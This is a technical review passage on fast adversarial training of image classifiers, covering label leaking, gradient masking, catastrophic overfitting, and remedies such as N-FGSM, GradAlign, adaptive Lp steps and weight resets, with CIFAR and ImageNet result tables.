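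Networks trained on steps computed from the true label were more accurate on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, an effect that Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly after a perturbation computed from the true label, but wrongly after one computed without it. A single step changes the picture so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, or when it took several steps. It was small on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network leaked 79 labels out of 10,000.

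Label leaking can't explain the collapse to 1.5%, because that network's training attack never used the true label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a more general explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training replaces the worst loss in the box with the loss at one corner, and a flexible network can make the loss at that corner small in two ways. It can have a low loss throughout the box, as intended, or its loss can curve so sharply near the picture that the linear approximation picks a harmless corner while the loss stays high elsewhere in the box.

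With the earlier one-coordinate loss, max(0.1δ, −2δ − 1), training would use the end of the box where the loss is 0.1 rather than the end where it is 1.

A small change to the weights usually leaves sign(g) unchanged, so each gradient descent update treats the chosen corner as fixed and lowers the loss there. The slopes at the original picture may change sign as a side effect.

Tramèr and colleagues looked for this distortion in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single step reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. (The paper says "within 19%" of the optimum, but the fall to 7% would then mean that the single-step attack had improved.) The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had not vanished, since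 its average norm was larger in the trained network (0.17, compared with 0.10), but it had become a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the box.

The adversarially trained Inception v3 made more errors on perturbations computed on another network than on those computed on itself. At a limit of 16/256, its error rate was 26.6% with the single step computed on itself and 36.3% with steps computed on an undefended Inception v4. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the network's gradients have become less useful to an attacker but the adversarial examples still exist.

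Tramèr and colleagues also used an attack that starts with a random step. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker moves every entry up or down by α at random, computes the gradient there, and takes a sign step of size ε − α. An entry ends at its limit if both moves are in the same direction. If they are in opposite directions, it ends |ε − 2α| from its original value, so the result is usually not a corner.

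The attack's success on adversarially trained networks does not show that training caused gradient masking, because Tramèr and colleagues found that the attack also beat the fast gradient sign method on ordinary networks. According to the review, this success is further evidence of masking because a partly random direction should not beat the true gradient, but the transfer results are better evidence. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues computed some of the training perturbations on other networks with fixed weights, whose gradients the training could not distort. This improved robustness to transferred attacks.

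### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training in 2020 with a different random start. Their method, as Goodwin and colleagues restate it, draws each entry of δ uniformly between −ε and ε, computes the gradient g at that point, adds α·sign(g) to δ, and clips the result to the box. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those trained with PGD, even against strong attacks.

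The random start moves the training perturbations away from the corners. If α = ε and the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, half of the entries end at their limits and the rest end somewhere between 0 and the limit. Entries move 0.75ε on average in the direction of their slopes, so under the linear approximation the perturbation gives 75% of the best corner's gain.

Wong and colleagues also drew attention to a sudden failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to multi-step attacks dropping to zero within a few epochs while robustness to the fast gradient sign method rises rapidly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a second run, measured more often, the fall took 75 batches.

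The collapse is hard to detect from the usual training measurements. In Pan's measurements, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse. Testing with a short attack can also be misleading. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the network.

Random starts delay the failure to larger limits but don't prevent it. Mehouachi and Jabari report that a wide ResNet trained with a random start on CIFAR-10 had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255. At 8/255, they report 35.77% under AutoAttack in one table and 0.00% under 50 steps of PGD in another. These results conflict because PGD is normally the weaker test, so the two figures probably describe different runs or checkpoints.

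### Competing explanations and their remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) blamed the collapse in robustness on a loss of local linearity. If gradients at nearby points have different directions, sign(g) at the original picture is a poor guide to the best corner. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes such differences, so it tests the explanation fairly directly. The timing in Pan's runs also fits, since the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before robustness collapsed. But poor alignment may be an early stage of the collapse rather than its cause.

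Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) argued that training checks only the far end of the step. It would therefore miss the peak partway along the step in the two-unit ReLU function described earlier. The remedy is to try shorter steps in the same direction. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2016. Networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so the researchers drew a new value at random for each picture.

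A third explanation concerns the sign operation, which changes entries with tiny slopes by the same full amount as entries with steep ones. ZeroGrad (2021) leaves the entries with the smallest slopes unchanged. The attack loses little strength because these entries contribute little to the linear gain. Stable training under this change would support the explanation, though the shorter perturbation could also be responsible.

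De Jorge and colleagues (2022) concluded that earlier random starts used too little noise. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a wider range and does not clip the result to the box. If the noise runs from −2ε to 2ε and the step is ε, half of the entries end up beyond the limit and a quarter have the opposite sign to the gradient. Under the linear approximation, these perturbations still raise the loss by as much on average as the best corner does. The noise changes where the attacker computes the gradient, as well as the perturbation's size and direction, so the method's success does not show which of these changes matters.

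Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented these methods with one architecture and one training schedule. The table gives their AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255, averaged over three runs, with training times relative to plain single-step training:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Relative time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |
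| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 0.95 |
| Shorter steps (Kim and colleagues) | 38.33% | 18.83% | 1.06 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 0.96 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 2.81 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 3.52 |

The table understates the damage from catastrophic overfitting, because Pan and Yao test the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. The first row therefore probably comes from networks saved before the collapse, which Pan places at epochs 19 to 21 of 100 for this kind of training.

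GradAlign scores higher than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and GradAlign takes almost three times as long to train. Kim and colleagues' method scores 51.46% under 50 steps of PGD, which is 13 points higher than its score under AutoAttack, while the gap for N-FGSM is 5 points. The wider gap suggests that PGD still follows misleading gradients on networks trained with Kim and colleagues' method.

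Encouraging linearity does not always prevent failure. ELLE, another method with a linearity penalty, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 across three networks. The standard deviation was 25.27 points, so at least one network must have had very little robustness.

A more recent explanation focuses on the training examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies "abnormal" examples, where the attack step lowers the loss it was meant to raise. A few appear before the collapse, and penalizing this symptom can prevent it, but the method doesn't work everywhere. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a version of it averaged 8.74% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, compared with 18.79% for N-FGSM.

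*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular pattern in the input. The network overfits to the perturbation as if it were such a trigger. This resembles label leaking, where the network also learns to use the perturbation as a clue.

### Choosing the norm from the gradient

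Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that catastrophic overfitting is common under an L-infinity limit but not under a Euclidean one. Their comparison is uneven because their Euclidean limit was 32/255, or about 0.125, while a corner of the 8/255 box is 1.74 from its centre. Goodwin and colleagues provide better support for the observation, because their single-step training with a random start worked at a Euclidean limit of 1.0. This training gave slightly less robustness than seven-step training against large perturbations and slightly more against small ones. But they tested the best epoch of each run, so their results would not show a later collapse.

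To explain the difference, Mehouachi and Jabari used the participation ratio, (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which is low when a few entries dominate the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the ratio dropped sharply as the network collapsed. They concluded that concentrated gradients cause the failure when combined with an L-infinity limit. The drop alone shows only a correlation, since a collapsing network might produce concentrated gradients for some other reason.

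One remedy replaces the sign step with the steepest step under an Lp norm, which moves entries with small slopes less. The first experiments kept p fixed. With p at 2 or 4, training stayed stable, but accuracy under 50 steps of PGD was only 20% to 40%. Values of 32 or more gave better robustness at first and then led to collapse. CIFAR-100 networks already failed at p = 16.

The adaptive method chooses p separately for each picture. If θ is the angle between g and sign(g), the aim is to reduce it by a fraction β. The rule is:

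q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH, and then p = q/(q − 1)

Here ΔH is the entropy gap, Mehouachi and Jabari's term for the average of log|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the ordinary average of log|gᵢ|. It is zero when all slopes have the same absolute value and positive otherwise. For q close to 1, the cosine between the gradient and the Lp step is roughly cos θ·(1 + (q − 1)ΔH). Setting this equal to the cosine of the smaller angle gives the rule.

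For g = (3, −1, 0.5), θ is 35.8° and ΔH is 0.52. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 32.2° and the rule gives p ≈ 13. At ε = 0.1, the step is about (0.097, −0.089, 0.084), compared with the corner (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The step's actual angle to the gradient is 32.3°, close to the target, so the approximation works well here.

They recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.1. For Gaussian slopes, ΔH is log 2, or about 0.69, so β = 0.01 gives p ≈ 143 and β = 0.1 gives p ≈ 16.

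The rule shortens the perturbation as well as changing its direction. A step of size ε in an Lp norm lies inside the box, and its entries get smaller as the image gets larger. With Gaussian slopes, the average entry moves 94% of ε on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.01, but only about 46% of ε on ImageNet with β = 0.1, the value used there. Shorter perturbations could prevent collapse by themselves, whatever their angle to the gradient.

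The ImageNet experiments started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and continued with 15 epochs of adversarial training. These are the robust accuracies under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts:

| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| Random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive Lp | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

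At 6/255, the collapsed network still classified 48.55% of unaltered pictures correctly, almost the same as the Lp network's 48.61%. The Lp method was 2.67 percentage points more robust than N-FGSM, although Mehouachi and Jabari took the other three rows of results from de Jorge and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the experiments.

If the slopes were roughly Gaussian, the Lp method moved entries by less than 3/255 on average when ε was 6/255. Training with full sign steps did not collapse at 4/255, so the smaller movement could explain some of the Lp method's stability. Training with sign steps of the same average length, then testing at 6/255, would show how much the choice of norm adds.

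The method's lead also shrinks under stronger attacks. For wide ResNets trained at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the method beat N-FGSM by 12 percentage points under PGD (37.16% against 25.11%) but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack (25.89% against 22.50%).

Mehouachi and Jabari also ran their method under Pan and Yao's protocol. On CIFAR-10, the Lp step alone reached 46.77% accuracy under AutoAttack. This is 9.5 points above plain sign-step training with almost the same compute, but below N-FGSM and GradAlign. On CIFAR-100, the same setting led to catastrophic overfitting late in training, after the checkpoint they tested.

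For their best CIFAR-10 result, 49.62%, they also started the attack from a noisy picture and added a consistency term to the training loss that penalized differences between the logits before and after the attack step. Training took 1.42 times as long as plain sign-step training.

A control with the same two ingredients but an ordinary sign step gives the clearest evidence of what the Lp step contributes. Two of the three sign-step networks averaged 49.34%, almost as high as the Lp networks. The third collapsed, and its best checkpoint reached only 39.21%, while all three Lp networks stayed stable. The Lp step seems to help mainly by preventing occasional failures, though there were only three runs of each and the Lp steps were also shorter.

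Their theory suggests why noise might help. They prove that adding independent random noise to a gradient probably raises its participation ratio if the noise is larger than enough of the gradient's small entries. Noise smaller than every entry slightly lowers the expected ratio. The result does not apply directly to N-FGSM, which adds noise to the image, because noise in the image may not produce independent noise in the gradient.

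### Moving the weights back

Pan tested a different explanation by changing the weights directly. Every 100 batches during plain sign-step training on CIFAR-10, he saved the current weights and a running average of past weights in which each batch counted for 0.05%. When the current network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, the averaged network's accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attacks at each point. On the lines that ended in collapsed networks, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does almost nothing to bring them back.

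This suggested resetting the current weights to the averaged weights when robustness drops. Pan added this reset to a stronger single-step method that penalizes differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of four collapsed with a reset after any drop of more than eight points in held-out PGD accuracy. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly matching multi-step training with averaged weights, and took about half the time.

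Only one of the four runs triggered a reset. For that random seed, resetting at a fixed epoch also saved training, and the run reached a final accuracy of 49.99%. When Pan raised the threshold to ten points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had also started to drift, and the run ended at 7.94% accuracy.

These experiments are stronger causal evidence than a drop in the participation ratio, because Pan changed the weights and measured the effect. They show that returning to the averaged weights can stop a collapse, but they don't show what starts the drift. The reset also failed for plain sign-step training, the method in which Pan had measured the drift. There, the averaged weights eventually drifted too, and an unlimited version of the reset was triggered 68 times in 100 epochs.

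The repeated runs are weak evidence, since Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The trigger also works only if PGD accuracy falls when a network collapses. One collapsed network kept a high PGD accuracy on held-out pictures while its robustness on the test set disappeared, so this trigger would have missed it.
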